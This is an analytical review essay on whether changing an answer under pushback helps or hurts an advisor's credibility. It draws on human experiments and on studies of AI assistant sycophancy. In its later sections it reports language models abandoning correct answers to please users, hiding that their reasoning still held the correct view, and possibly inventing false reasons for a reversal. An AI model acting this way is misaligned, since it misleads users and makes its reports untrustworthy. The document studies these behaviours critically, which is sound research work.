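The experiments avoid these problems by holding the original mistake constant. In one, 311 people recruited online imagined being investors at a pitch competition. A moderator who had founded more than ten successful businesses pointed out that an entrepreneur had left labour costs out of his projected profits, which should have been 5% lower. Half the participants read that the entrepreneur updated the figures, and the other half read that he insisted they were correct.

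On seven-point scales, participants rated the entrepreneur who backed down as more intelligent than the one who did not (5.13 against 3.97), but less confident (4.50 against 5.65). They were more willing to see him advance (4.95 against 3.45). In a statistical analysis of that 1.50-point advantage, seeming more intelligent contributed 0.87 points and seeming less confident took away 0.20.

People relying on the confidence heuristic would favour the entrepreneur who stuck to his figures, but participants could see that his confidence was unfounded. Unjustified confidence also damaged credibility in the witness experiments.

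Seeming less confident after a change of mind matters more in some jobs than in others. Another 186 participants read about two people in a debate who had both heard facts contradicting their positions. One changed position and the other didn't. When participants had to choose the better engineer, 72.9% picked the person who had changed position, compared with only 48.9% when they had to choose a motivational speaker. John and colleagues found a similar difference between judges and politicians: a change of mind helped a judge's chances of being hired more than a politician's.

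### Why people refuse to change

People who hold firm seem to know how others will see them. John and colleagues asked 198 participants why an indigenous community in Chile had refused a power company's offers for its land. The experimenters then showed them a quotation that contradicted their answer and told them to imagine either changing their minds or not. Participants correctly predicted that changing would make them seem more intelligent but less confident.

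John and colleagues prefer embarrassment as the explanation. In their last experiment, 816 people faced the same choice for real, some knowing that one person would evaluate them and others that twenty would. With one evaluator, 56.3% changed their answer, compared with 50.6% with twenty. This is weak support for the explanation, because a gap of that size between groups of about 400 could easily arise by chance and, judging by the paper's coefficients, audience size made a difference in only one of two payment conditions.

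If embarrassment keeps advisors from admitting mistakes, their firmness is weaker evidence that they are right. Suppose an advisor's first answers are right 80% of the time, but the advisor hates to concede and, when challenged, abandons only 5% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. An answer this advisor sticks to is 83% likely to be right, barely more than the 80% before the challenge. An AI assistant presumably has no pride to protect, so embarrassment is unlikely to be why it sticks to an answer.

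### Facts, opinions and bare disagreement

Changing one's mind did not always make a person look intelligent. In an experiment in an appendix to John and colleagues' paper, 645 participants judged someone who had said whether capital punishment deters crime. For half of the participants, the experimenters presented this as a question of fact, to answer "based on the available evidence", and the person then read about a study that contradicted their answer. For the other half, it was a question of personal opinion, and the person learned only that another participant had given the opposite answer in a poll.

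Participants rated the judgment of people who backed down higher than that of people who held firm on the factual version (4.72 against 3.81), but lower on the opinion version (3.74 against 4.60). Ratings of intelligence and likability showed the same pattern. The table compares the intelligence ratings with those from the business-plan experiment and from a pilot study about the Chilean land dispute.

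| Topic and reason to change | Intelligence of those who changed and held firm | Confidence of those who changed and held firm |
|---|---|---|
| Business plan: an expert points out an error | 5.13 and 3.97 | 4.50 and 5.65 |
| Land dispute: one resident's account | 5.10 and 3.74 | 4.61 and 5.54 |
| Capital punishment as fact: a research study | 4.29 and 3.93 | 3.17 and 5.65 (both versions combined) |
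| Capital punishment as opinion: someone else disagrees | 3.65 and 4.53 | 3.17 and 5.65 (both versions combined) |

John and colleagues conclude that the effect of backing down depends on whether the issue is factual. They relate their result for matters of opinion to a 1974 experiment by Cialdini, Braver and Lewis. Observers in that experiment watched one person try to change another's mind on a matter of taste, and they judged people who resisted to be more intelligent. Someone who drops a preference because another person doesn't share it may seem unable to think for themselves.

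But the two versions also differed in whether the person had a reason to change. The person had one in the factual version, but in the opinion version had only learned that somebody disagreed. The results may therefore show that people approve of changes based on evidence and disapprove of changes made without it, whatever the topic. Deterrence is an empirical question in both versions, so the fact and opinion questions differed mostly in wording.

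An assistant that abandons a correct answer because a user says "I don't think that's right" matches neither version of the experiment. The question is factual, but the user disagrees without offering evidence. If people care mainly about the type of question, giving in might look intelligent. If they care about the reason for the change, it should look bad, at least to a bystander who can see that the user offered no evidence. The experiment doesn't show which prediction is right because it didn't include a factual question where the advisor faced only disagreement.

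The penalty for changing without evidence also seems larger than the reward for changing with it. On the opinion version, people who changed were rated 0.88 points lower on intelligence than those who held firm, but on the factual version they were rated only 0.36 points higher. The reward was larger for the business plan, perhaps because an omission in the arithmetic is harder to dispute than a single study of a contested policy.

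In the factual version, participants approved of the change of mind whichever way the study pointed. Some read about a person who had said capital punishment deters crime and then learned of a study suggesting it doesn't, and others read about the reverse. The two conclusions can't both be right, so participants were apparently rewarding people for having a reason to change rather than for ending up right.

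### Who collected the data

The third author of this paper, Francesca Gino, is a former Harvard Business School professor. *About 'Many Co-Authors'*, by Bazerman, Minson and colleagues, reports that in June 2023, after an 18-month inquiry into her work, Harvard placed her on leave and asked for the retraction of four articles she had co-authored, citing concerns about data tampering. *Honesty papers retracted for data 'discrepancies'* (O'Grady, 2023) reports that colleagues were widening their scrutiny of her work after the retractions.

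Gino denies the allegations. She sued Harvard in 2023, and the university revoked her tenure in 2025. A federal judge ruled against her on all eight claims in November 2026, as Chavez (2026) reported in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial*. She has since asked him to reconsider her breach of contract claim, according to Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling*.

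How far her other papers can be trusted depends largely on who handled the data. Uri, Joe and Leif (2023), who published the evidence against the four articles, wrote in *Data Falsificada (Part 2)* that, as far as they knew, none of her co-authors had helped collect the data for the studies in question. John and colleagues thank several research assistants in their paper but don't state who collected the data for any of its studies. The paper links to a public archive of data and materials, which lets other researchers check the calculations but not how the data were produced. Its entry in Harvard's repository has no retraction notice, but that is only weak reassurance.

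Six of Gino's collaborators set up a website, Many Co-Authors, and asked her 143 co-authors to state, for each study in 138 papers, whether she had been involved in collecting the data. The site publishes the replies without vetting them, so even a clear answer would not prove whether she was involved.

The results on backing down need support from research in which Gino had no part, although nothing here shows that they are false. The same caution applies to her experiments on paid advice, described earlier. The 1974 study supports the finding that people can look less intelligent for giving in, and the snowfall experiments support the preference for changing over persisting in an error. Neither measured the combination of higher ratings for intelligence and lower ratings for confidence, so that finding depends on this one paper.

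### Scientists and news organisations that admit mistakes

Altenmüller, Nuding and Gollwitzer (2021), cited in Sen and Lee's *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust* (2026), found that researchers seemed more trustworthy and credible to the public when they criticised their own work and said they intended to do better. This finding comes from a separate group of researchers and agrees with the idea that admitting a mistake can help a person's reputation for competence.

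The finding is about self-criticism combined with a plan to improve, and simply changing an answer involves neither. A scientist who reports a flaw in their own study also has something to lose, which makes the admission more believable. An assistant that gives in to a user has nothing obvious to lose and may please the user.

Corrections don't always help the source that makes them. Sen and Lee also cite work by Freitag and colleagues on news organisations, whose retractions made people's beliefs more accurate but reduced trust. Perhaps many readers learned of the error only from the retraction. Even an honest correction may leave a source less trusted than if nobody had noticed the error. A correction should look much better when people already know about the error and are waiting to see what the source will do, as in the business-plan experiment.

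### A chatbot that corrected itself

Sen and Lee tested self-correction by a chatbot called Drew. They had 120 people chat with Drew for about 15 minutes about topics such as their day and their favourite dishes. During the chat, Drew made a false health claim, either that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron or that people who can't fall asleep should stay in bed. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a webpage or from a second chatbot, Dr. Kerry, presented as an expert. They then rated Drew on seven-point scales.

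| Source of the correction | Drew's trustworthiness | Drew's expertise | Fall in belief in the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 | 2.79 |
| Webpage | 4.76 | 4.78 | 2.61 |
| Expert chatbot | 4.79 | 4.72 | 3.00 |

The corrections worked about equally well, but participants trusted Drew more and thought it more expert when it had corrected itself. The differences in trustworthiness were about 0.8 points, but with so few participants, the true differences could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.4 points. Judging by the reported degrees of freedom, the main tests included only 102 people, 18 fewer than Sen and Lee recruited.

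Sen and Lee conclude that only self-correction fixed the error without damaging Drew's credibility. The experiment can't establish this, because participants rated Drew only once, after the correction, and there were no comparison groups in which Drew made no error or the error went uncorrected. Self-correction might have preserved Drew's credibility, increased it or only reduced the damage.

Sen and Lee cite a study by Bluvstein and colleagues in which people saw agents that corrected their own errors as more humanlike and capable than agents that made none. The study's title refers to errors in text-based communication, which may not be errors of fact, so people might find a wrong statement about health harder to forgive.

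Drew may also have benefited simply from delivering the correction, which was a chance to look knowledgeable. Drew asked for the participant's reasoning, presented evidence against the false statement and invited reflection. In the other groups, the webpage or Dr. Kerry delivered the correction, and Drew never acknowledged being wrong. Drew's higher ratings could therefore reflect a good explanation as well as approval of the admission.

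Participants' comments suggest that the admission mattered. Several took Drew's correction as a sign of honesty or said that Drew had made the mistake in good faith. One said it showed that Drew "learns and updates his sources when he is wrong". When the correction came from elsewhere, some became suspicious of Drew's motives, and one decided that his friendliness had been a cover for lying.

Nobody had asked Drew for the correction, and it went against what many participants had come to believe, because Drew had earlier told them the false statement. An assistant that capitulates moves towards what the user has just said. Drew's higher ratings are therefore evidence about self-correction, and they don't show that people will trust an assistant more for giving way.

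### Can a capitulation pass for a self-correction?

An assistant that gives way to pressure may not say so. It may apologise, thank the user and explain that it confused two medicines or misread the question, even if it did neither. John and colleagues leave to future research whether people who change position seem more confident if they present the change as a response to evidence, and how observers react on learning that someone changed publicly while privately keeping the old belief. Sen and Lee also leave it to future work to vary how a chatbot acknowledges its error. Any claim about whether an invented reason can disguise a capitulation is therefore an inference.

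A false reason for changing advice may work almost as well as a true one if people rarely examine how good the reason is. The experimenters planned both Drew's error and its correction, yet participants inferred from the wording that Drew had checked its claims and learned from its mistakes. In the land-dispute study, one resident's account was enough to make a change look intelligent, although one person's view is weak evidence about a whole community.

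This disguise could also change what people blame the assistant for. Sen and Lee draw on a distinction by Kim, Ferrin and colleagues between failures of competence and failures of integrity. On their account, the best way to recover from a failure of competence is to show that you can find and fix the problem. Telling users what they want to hear is closer to a failure of integrity. An assistant that calls its first answer a slip presents the change as a repaired failure of competence, which people may forgive more easily.

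An advisor's explanation for changing an answer should count for less if someone merely giving in to pressure could easily have produced it. Suppose half of all advisors respond to pushback by rechecking the answer, and then abandon 2% of right answers and 40% of wrong ones. The other half give in half the time, whether or not the answer is right. If first answers are right 80% of the time, the first group reverses in 9.6% of cases and the second in 50%, so 84% of reversals come from the second group. Across both groups, the first answer is still 70% likely to be right after a reversal.

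Now suppose the advisor adds a convincing explanation. If 90% of the careful advisors can give one but only 20% of the others can, hearing one lowers the chance that the advisor was merely giving in to pressure from 84% to 54%. If 90% of both kinds can give one, the chance stays at 84%. Human advisors may find it awkward to make up a reason on the spot, but a language model can write a plausible one in seconds, so its explanation alone should count for little. An explanation the user can check, such as a passage in a named reference book, should count for more because checking it gives the user evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant's honesty.

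Presenting a change made under pressure as self-correction may also become less convincing with repetition. Sen and Lee cite research by Esterwood and Robert on robots that repeatedly let people down, in which no apology, denial, explanation or promise fully restored trust. They contrast this with a study by Pareek and colleagues in which a system improved and people ended up trusting it more than they had at the start. A user who keeps hearing the same apology may reasonably stop believing that the assistant has checked anything.

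A user who can't check the explanation could push back against the new answer too. In the example, a careful advisor who has just changed would change again only about 8% of the time, because the new answer is usually right, while an advisor who gives way regardless would change again 50% of the time. A second reversal would raise the chance that the advisor is just giving way from 84% to 97%. If the advisor stood by the new answer, that chance would fall only to 74%, because an advisor who gives way regardless still holds firm half the time.

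## When the person judging the change is the one who demanded it

In most experiments on reversals, the people judging the advisor didn't ask for the change. They read about an entrepreneur who corrects his figures or see a snowfall forecast change overnight. But a user who tells an assistant that its answer is wrong is pushing for a change. If the assistant gives way, it also tells the user they were right, which may affect what they think of the assistant.

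Even if both reason well, a challenger and a bystander can reach opposite conclusions about the same reversal. Suppose an assistant is right 75% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and it says that two medicines are safe to take together. A bystander with no opinion should be 75% sure that this is right. The challenger was 90% sure, before asking, that the medicines aren't safe. If the challenger's evidence is independent of the assistant's, the odds that the assistant is wrong are:

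(0.90 / 0.10) × (0.25 / 0.75) = 3

The challenger should therefore still be 75% sure that the medicines aren't safe. The assistant then gives way, as it would have whether or not the medicines were safe. The bystander will think it probably abandoned a correct answer, while the challenger will think it probably corrected a wrong one.

Challengers also know why they objected. A bystander who reads "I don't think that's right" sees an objection without evidence. The person who typed it may be remembering a warning on a packet, and so may feel that the assistant had good reason to change, even though they never mentioned the warning to it.

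### How persuaders respond when someone gives in

In the 1974 experiment by Cialdini, Braver and Lewis, persuaders challenged people's views, and bystanders who observed thought less of those who gave in. According to John and colleagues, giving in affected how competent someone seemed to the bystanders but not how warm.

John and colleagues describe only the observers' ratings, so their account confirms the result for bystanders but doesn't show how persuaders judged the people they had convinced. Persuaders might naturally show the opposite pattern and think better of those people.

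*On Being Influenced While Trying to Persuade* (Prislin et al., 2011) describes a 1992 experiment by Cialdini, Green and Rusch in which a persuader and the person they had tried to persuade later swapped roles and discussed a new topic. Persuaders accepted arguments from people who had yielded to them and rejected arguments from people who had resisted. If users treat assistants the same way, an assistant that gives way on one question will have more influence on the next.

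However, the persuaders reciprocated agreement more strongly than resistance, which suggested they may have been trying to make a good impression. Someone alone with an assistant has less reason to try to make one.

Prislin and colleagues' own experiment tested how winning agreement affects the persuader. Each of 155 students played a political candidate and argued for a position on ten social issues, one at a time, in front of three voters. The voters worked for the experimenters and followed a script. On the first five issues, either two of the three agreed with the candidate or none did. On the last five, the voters either continued as before or two of them switched from agreeing to disagreeing, or the reverse.

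Coders then watched videos with the voters' responses removed. They assessed the candidates' certainty from fidgeting, self-touching and disturbances in speech, and rated from 0 to 4 how effectively the candidates argued. The certainty scores are standardised, so zero is about average.

| Voters' responses | Certainty on the fifth and last issues | Effectiveness on the fifth and last issues |
|---|---|---|
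| Most agreed throughout | 0.11 and 0.50 | 2.64 and 2.50 |
| Most agreed, then all disagreed | 0.12 and −0.32 | 2.63 and 1.87 |
| All disagreed throughout | −0.09 and −0.54 | 2.00 and 1.32 |
| All disagreed, then most agreed | −0.14 and 0.37 | 1.97 and 2.58 |

Candidates who gained the voters' support seemed more certain and argued better by the end, and the opposite was true of those who lost it. This doesn't show what the candidates thought of the voters. The voters also never reversed an answer, because each round was about a new issue. But if agreement makes people more certain, it could affect how they judge advisors, since people seem to use their own certainty to decide whom to trust.

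### Why agreement can be a sign of accuracy

Two people who answer a two-choice question independently will agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement rate = *a* × *b* + (1 − *a*) × (1 − *b*)

An advisee who is right 70% of the time will agree with an 80% accurate advisor on 62% of questions and with a 60% accurate advisor on 54%. Someone who gets no feedback can therefore find the better advisor by counting agreements. But the agreement rate understates both advisors' accuracy and shrinks the 20-point difference between them to 8 points.

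The count is more useful if people give more weight to questions they feel sure about. Suppose, as in an earlier example, that half of advisors are skilled and right 90% of the time, while the other half are unskilled and right 60% of the time. If the advisee is 90% sure of an answer, a skilled advisor will agree 82% of the time and an unskilled one 58% of the time.

chance of skill after agreement = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.58) = 59%

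chance of skill after disagreement = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.42) = 30%

If the advisee is only 60% sure, the figures are 53% and 47%, so the advisor's response reveals very little. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, call this strategy the agreement-in-confidence heuristic and propose that people use their own confidence as a substitute for feedback. If you are nearly certain of an answer, anyone who disagrees is probably wrong, so you have reason to rely on them less in future.

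The same calculation shows what an assistant might gain by giving way. After the assistant disagrees, a user who was 90% sure of their own answer should put the chance that the assistant is skilled at 30%. If the assistant then gives way and the user counts only its final answer, the figure rises to 59%. But if the assistant would have given way whether or not it was skilled, the change is no evidence of skill, and the figure should stay at 30%. If unskilled assistants give way more readily, the figure should drop below 30%.

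### Learning whom to trust without feedback

Pescetelli and Yeung tested the heuristic in three experiments. Participants saw two boxes of dots for a fraction of a second, judged which contained more, and rated their confidence. They then heard an advisor's opinion and could revise their answer. The experimenters adjusted the difficulty so that each person's first answer was right about 70% of the time. Only half the participants learned after each trial whether their final answer was right.

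The first experiment, with 46 participants, used advisors whose errors were independent of the participants'. Two of the four advisors were right 80% of the time and the other two 60%. In each pair, one advisor was well calibrated and always right after saying "I'm sure", while the other was no more accurate when sure than when unsure. All four expressed confidence equally often, so participants couldn't favour an advisor just for sounding sure more often.

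Over 500 trials, accurate advisors influenced participants more than inaccurate ones, and well-calibrated advisors more than poorly calibrated ones. This was true even of the 23 people who received no feedback. Their ratings of the advisors' competence followed the same pattern but narrowly missed statistical significance, so the evidence is weaker for the ratings than for the advisors' influence. The groups were also too small to show that people learned equally well with and without feedback.

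Participants judging dots could learn from agreement, and they often knew when they had seen clearly. Agreement couldn't help participants tell the assistants apart in the experiments where people without feedback kept relying on an AI assistant that was always wrong, because every assistant agreed with them equally often. The two findings therefore need not conflict.

### When the advisor shares the advisee's mistakes

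Agreement is a poor guide to accuracy when advisor and advisee make the same errors. In their second experiment, also with 46 people, Pescetelli and Yeung varied accuracy and agreement separately by making each advisor's answer depend on whether the participant's first answer was right. The table shows what each advisor did in a typical set of ten trials, in which the participant was right seven times.

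| Advisor | Agreed when the participant was right | Agreed when the participant was wrong | Advisor's accuracy | Overall agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, often agreed | 6.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 80% | 80% |
| Accurate, agreed less | 5.5 of 7 | 0.5 of 3 | 80% | 60% |
| Inaccurate, often agreed | 5.5 of 7 | 2.5 of 3 | 60% | 80% |
| Inaccurate, agreed less | 4.5 of 7 | 1.5 of 3 | 60% | 60% |

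The accurate advisor that agreed less was the most useful for catching mistakes, because it disagreed on nearly all the trials the participant had got wrong. The inaccurate advisor that often agreed repeated most of those mistakes.

Without feedback, participants rated advisors who agreed with them more often as more competent, and accuracy had no detectable effect on these ratings. Accuracy slightly affected how much advisors influenced participants' decisions, but agreement had a larger effect. With feedback, accuracy mattered most, but participants still gave advisors extra credit for agreeing. These effects carried over to later trials, so advisors who usually agreed were more persuasive even when they disagreed. An assistant that changes its answer because a user demands it could therefore gain influence over that user on unrelated questions.

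Participants could in principle have noticed that something was wrong. The formula above implies that even an infallible advisor with independent judgment would agree with someone who is right 70% of the time on only 70% of two-choice questions. An advisor who agrees on 80% must share some of that person's errors. An assistant that always gives way would agree on all ten trials and be right on seven, as often as the user would be without it. Users who overestimate their own accuracy would find this record less suspicious.

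The third experiment, with 48 participants in the analysis, examined the role of confidence. All three advisors were equally accurate and agreed with participants equally often overall. One agreed more when participants were right and confident, another agreed more when they were right but unsure, and the third's agreement didn't depend on confidence. Without feedback, participants rated the advisor who confirmed their confident judgments highest, but its lead was statistically significant only over the third advisor. The results offer limited support for the idea that people weight agreement by confidence.

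Participants who received feedback gave the highest ratings to the advisor who agreed with them more when they were unsure. Someone who is already certain gains little from hearing that another person agrees, so these participants seemed to value advice that told them something new. Participants who received no feedback preferred advice that confirmed what they already believed.

Pescetelli and Yeung also simulated larger groups in which two sets of agents began with opposite biases. When agents learned the right answers or consulted each other at random, the biases soon faded. When they had little feedback and chose advisors they trusted, they kept consulting agents who shared their bias, and the biases persisted. A user who keeps returning to whichever of several assistants agrees most might similarly hold on to their biases.

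These advisors differ from an assistant that gives in to a user's objection because participants couldn't see that the advice depended on their own answers. A user who objects to an assistant's first answer and then watches it change has a reason to discount the agreement. It is uncertain whether people do so, though Pescetelli and Yeung cite earlier work by Yaniv and colleagues in which people tended to ignore whether their sources were independent.

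### Trust in assistants that agree

An assistant's agreement is often weak evidence that the user is right. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested 11 language models, all available by 2025, on accounts of personal disputes in which online forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases.

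Cheng and colleagues then tested how this affects trust. In two experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute and read a reply that approved or disapproved of their behaviour. In one of these, the experimenters told half the participants that a person had written the reply. In the third experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with an assistant for eight rounds. The table shows how much higher participants rated the approving adviser on scales of about seven points.

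| Experiment | Participants | Performance trust | Moral trust | Likelihood of using it again |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, reply from an AI | 804 | +0.47 | +0.61 | +0.83 |
| Imagined dispute, reply supposedly from an AI or a person | 801 | +0.68 | +0.68 | +0.96 |
| Participant's own dispute, live chat | 800 | +0.43 | +0.45 | +0.61 |

In the two experiments that used only AI replies, approval raised performance trust (confidence in an adviser's ability) by 6 to 8% and moral trust (belief in its integrity) by 6 to 9%. These differences are modest, but the assistant seemed more honest when it flattered people, though flattery might have been expected to make it seem less so.

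In a 2025 preprint of the paper, Cheng and colleagues report that participants called the approving assistant "objective" or "fair" about as often as the disapproving one. In the live chats, the assistant's approval was based only on the participant's own account of the dispute, but participants don't seem to have made much allowance for this.

These differences may come as much from disapproval as from approval. In the live chats, the experimenters instructed one assistant to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to do the opposite. They did not include a neutral assistant, partly because people often took neutral replies as approval. The results therefore show that people trust a supportive assistant more than a condemning one, but not whether support raises trust above its usual level.

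In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people discuss three policy questions, such as whether a four-day working week should become standard, with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. They told one version to put accuracy ahead of agreement and to keep its position unless the user gave a good reason to change. They told two others to be agreeable, one more strongly than the other. The fourth version, the baseline, had no special instructions.

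Participants trusted the objective assistant less than the baseline, with average ratings of 3.73 and 4.26 on a five-point scale. They also found it less respectful and less satisfying than any of the others, although it had been instructed to remain respectful. The agreeable versions were not rated significantly higher than the baseline, possibly because the baseline was already agreeable. In separate tests, the baseline gave the answer that matched the user's stated opinion 72 to 80% of the time. An assistant unaffected by the user's opinion would do so about half the time.

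When a simulated user repeatedly challenged the assistants' answers to factual questions, the objective assistant finished with the right answer 81.9% of the time, compared with 59.6% for the baseline and 8.7% for the most agreeable version. Participants trusted the objective assistant less, but they never saw these tests and were discussing matters of opinion, so they had little chance to find out that it was more likely to stand by a correct answer.

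It isn't clear what participants disliked about the objective assistant. It disagreed more, but it may also have sounded colder, and Naveed and Fain did not vary disagreement and tone separately. They also cite other research in which greater agreement did not always increase trust. The effect depended on the task and on how the assistant expressed its agreement.

Both studies are about agreement in general, not about a reversal after pushback. Cheng and colleagues instructed their assistants to take one side throughout. Naveed and Fain instructed their most agreeable assistant to move towards the user's view after an objection, but they did not compare trust in conversations where it did so with trust in conversations where it didn't. Agreement that comes only after an objection could have a different effect. For example, one of the four items in Cheng and colleagues' measure of performance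 trust was whether the assistant was "consistent", and an assistant that had just contradicted itself might score poorly on that.

### Advisors who show trust in the advisee

Giving way may also suggest that the assistant respects the user's judgment. *Trust is a two-way street* (Haran and Weisel, 2025) found that people give more weight to advice from someone who has shown trust in them, even though showing trust is not evidence of how much the advisor knows.

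In their experiments, the advisor started with ten points, worth money, and could pass either one or all ten to another player. The experimenters tripled whatever the advisor passed, and the other player could later return some of it. Passing all ten showed that the advisor trusted the other player to be fair. Participants then estimated the average of 100 numbers after seeing a few of them, received the advisor's estimate and gave a final answer.

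One experiment had 609 participants in three groups. In the first, the advisor had trusted or distrusted the participant in a game. In the second, the participant had only watched the advisor trust or distrust someone else. In the third, a different player had trusted or distrusted the participant, and the advisor had not played.

| What participants experienced | Weight of advice after trust | Weight of advice after distrust |
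|---|---|---|
| The advisor trusted or distrusted them | 0.65 | 0.45 |
| They watched the advisor trust or distrust someone else | 0.62 | 0.51 |
| A different player trusted or distrusted them | 0.62 | 0.57 (not significant) |

The advice was the same in every case, but participants whose advisor had trusted them thought it was accurate in 5.17 of the eight rounds, compared with 4.05 for those whose advisor had distrusted them. Being trusted seems to have made people see the advisor as more competent, as well as making them want to reciprocate.

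Being trusted by an advisor also made participants rely more on poor advice. In another experiment, some advisors had seen only five of the numbers while participants had seen ten, so the best weight for those advisors' advice was 0.31. Participants whose advisor had trusted them gave the advice significantly more weight than that.

Onlookers responded in the same direction as people whom the advisor had trusted directly. Their response was about half as large, but the difference between the groups was not statistically significant. Onlookers may react differently when an advisor gives in, because handing over ten points looks generous to anyone watching, while abandoning an answer under pressure can look weak or foolish to everyone except the person who asked for the change.

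An advisor's distrust may have reduced the weight participants gave the advice more than an advisor's trust increased it. The weight was about 0.60 when the advisor had not played the game, 0.65 when the advisor had trusted the participant, and 0.45 when the advisor had distrusted the participant. Naveed and Fain's results are similar in that the objective assistant lost trust relative to the baseline, while extra agreeableness gained none. Giving way may therefore do more to keep a challenger's trust in an assistant than to increase it.

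Applying Haran and Weisel's results to capitulation is speculative. Their advisors risked real money, while an assistant gives up nothing by telling a user "you're right". The advisors also showed trust in a matter unrelated to their advice, before giving any. An assistant that capitulates shows respect by abandoning its advice, and a user who notices this may feel trusted but still wonder whether the assistant's next answer is reliable.

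## How users respond when an AI assistant gives way

Researchers have measured in detail how often AI assistants give way under pushback. They know much less about whether users notice, and less still about whether users rely on the assistant differently afterwards.

### How often assistants give way

How often an assistant gives way depends on what the user says. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models*, Jittham (2026) had six models judge whether 200 hotel reviews were genuine or fake, then challenged every answer. Each model changed between 4 and 11% of its answers when asked "Are you sure?" and told to reconsider, and between 15.5 and 34% when told it was wrong and given the opposite answer.

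These figures include corrections. On average, models went from right to wrong in 19.4% of trials and from wrong to right in 6.1%. Accuracy should therefore have fallen by about 13 percentage points, but Jittham reports a fall of only 6.3, from 60.4%, so the numbers can't all be correct. If the right-to-wrong figure is correct, the first answer was right in about 76% of reversals. If the reported fall in accuracy is correct instead, the share is about 62%. Either way, users would have been right more often if they had kept the model's first answer when it switched.

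The models Jittham tested, which included GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, were old by the end of 2026. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, tested eleven newer ones from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. They replayed short exchanges about 760,000 times. In each, the model had answered a question, the user added one line, and the model answered again. In a control version they deleted the user's line, because models sometimes change their answers just because they are asked again. Without that line, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer up to 26% of the time on longer arithmetic problems.

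Most of the questions asked whether someone in a short story had acted wrongly, so the results show how much the models changed their verdicts, not whether they became less accurate. The table shows how many percentage points more often four models changed their verdict than in the control version.

| Model | User states the opposite view fairly confidently | User hesitantly disputes the answer without giving another |
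|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 38.1 | 4.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 25.5 | 4.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.1 | 21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.9 | 15.2 |

Across ten models, the ranking by how much each gave way to a contrary opinion was almost unrelated to the ranking by how much each gave way to doubt expressed without an opinion (an average correlation of −0.01). A single capitulation rate is therefore a poor guide to what a particular user will see. Insults changed the models' answers less than polite challenges did, and Claude Opus 5 did not change its answers even on stories where they had varied.

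The model's uncertainty also made a large difference. When the user stated the opposite view, Claude Sonnet 5's rate rose by 91.7 points on the ten stories where its earlier answers had been most divided, and by 17.5 points on stories where it had given the same answer all 21 times. Users are thus most likely to see a reversal when the model was already unsure, though it can also reverse an answer it had given consistently.

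Huang and Zhang also gave six models arithmetic problems to tell corrections from capitulations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 usually responded to a challenge by redoing the calculation, and when it did, it reached the right answer 85 to 94% of the time. It dropped wrong answers far more often than right ones. When a fairly confident user contradicted Claude Haiku 4.5, it changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working, and it dropped right answers more often than wrong ones. Users therefore generally have reason to believe Sonnet's new answers and be suspicious of Haiku's, and visible working is a useful clue to whether a change is a correction. However, most of the models ran with their extended reasoning turned off, and they might recheck more often with it on.

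A single objection is also a mild test. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to play a mistaken user who argued for up to 25 turns and never conceded. The conversations started from 100 questions that contained a false assumption, such as that traffic lights detect waiting cars by their weight. The simulated user had to make a new argument each turn, usually a fallacious one, so the test involved more than pushback in the strict sense.

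| Model | Gave way within 5 turns | Gave way within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% |

These totals include the 2 to 8% of questions that a model got wrong from the start. Claude Sonnet 5 also judged whether each model had given way, and a person who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88. Emotional appeals weakened the models' positions more often than other tactics did. Few people would argue with an assistant for 25 turns, but the figures for five turns are already high.

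Tang and colleagues analysed turns in which a model gave way and they could read its reasoning. The reasoning still contained the correct position in 50 to 89% of these turns. In the conversation about traffic lights, DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning described agreement as a lie and included a plan to add a correction. The reply contained no correction, so a user who read only the reply would have seen an ordinary change of mind.

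### What users say they notice

TELUS Digital (2026), a company that sells AI training data and testing services, polled 1,000 US adults who use AI assistants. Of those polled, 60% had asked an assistant a question like "Are you sure?" at least a few times, but only 14% said it had changed its response. Of those who saw a change, 25% thought the new response was more accurate, 8% thought it was less accurate, 40% said it felt the same as the original, and 26% couldn't tell which was correct.

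The 14% is only about 140 people, and the 25% of them who saw an improvement are about 35. Sampling error alone could put the true figure for that 25% between 18 and 32%. It is also unclear what respondents counted as a change, and some of the 40% may have seen the same answer in different words.

The 14% could be consistent with the laboratory results. If everyone who saw a change was among the 60% who had asked, then 23% of those who asked saw one. In Jittham's experiment, "Are you sure?" changed about 7.8% of answers on average, so someone who asked three times would have about a 22% chance of seeing at least one change. The match may be a coincidence, because the poll did not record how often people asked or which models they used.

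Respondents who saw an answer change were about three times as likely to call the new answer better as to call it worse. They could have been right, depending on the model. TELUS Digital also tested four models on 200 maths and reasoning questions and described the results in its announcement. When asked "Are you sure?", Gemini 3 Pro kept most of its right answers and corrected some wrong ones, while GPT-5.2 more often abandoned right answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 often held firm against that question but gave way more readily when told "You are wrong". The company concluded that follow-up questions don't reliably improve accuracy. It has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the kind of services it went on to recommend, but the results for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 fit the pattern in independent research.

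The announcement does not report whether seeing a change affected people's trust. Although 88% of respondents had seen an AI make mistakes, only 15% always checked its answers against other sources, and 30% usually did.

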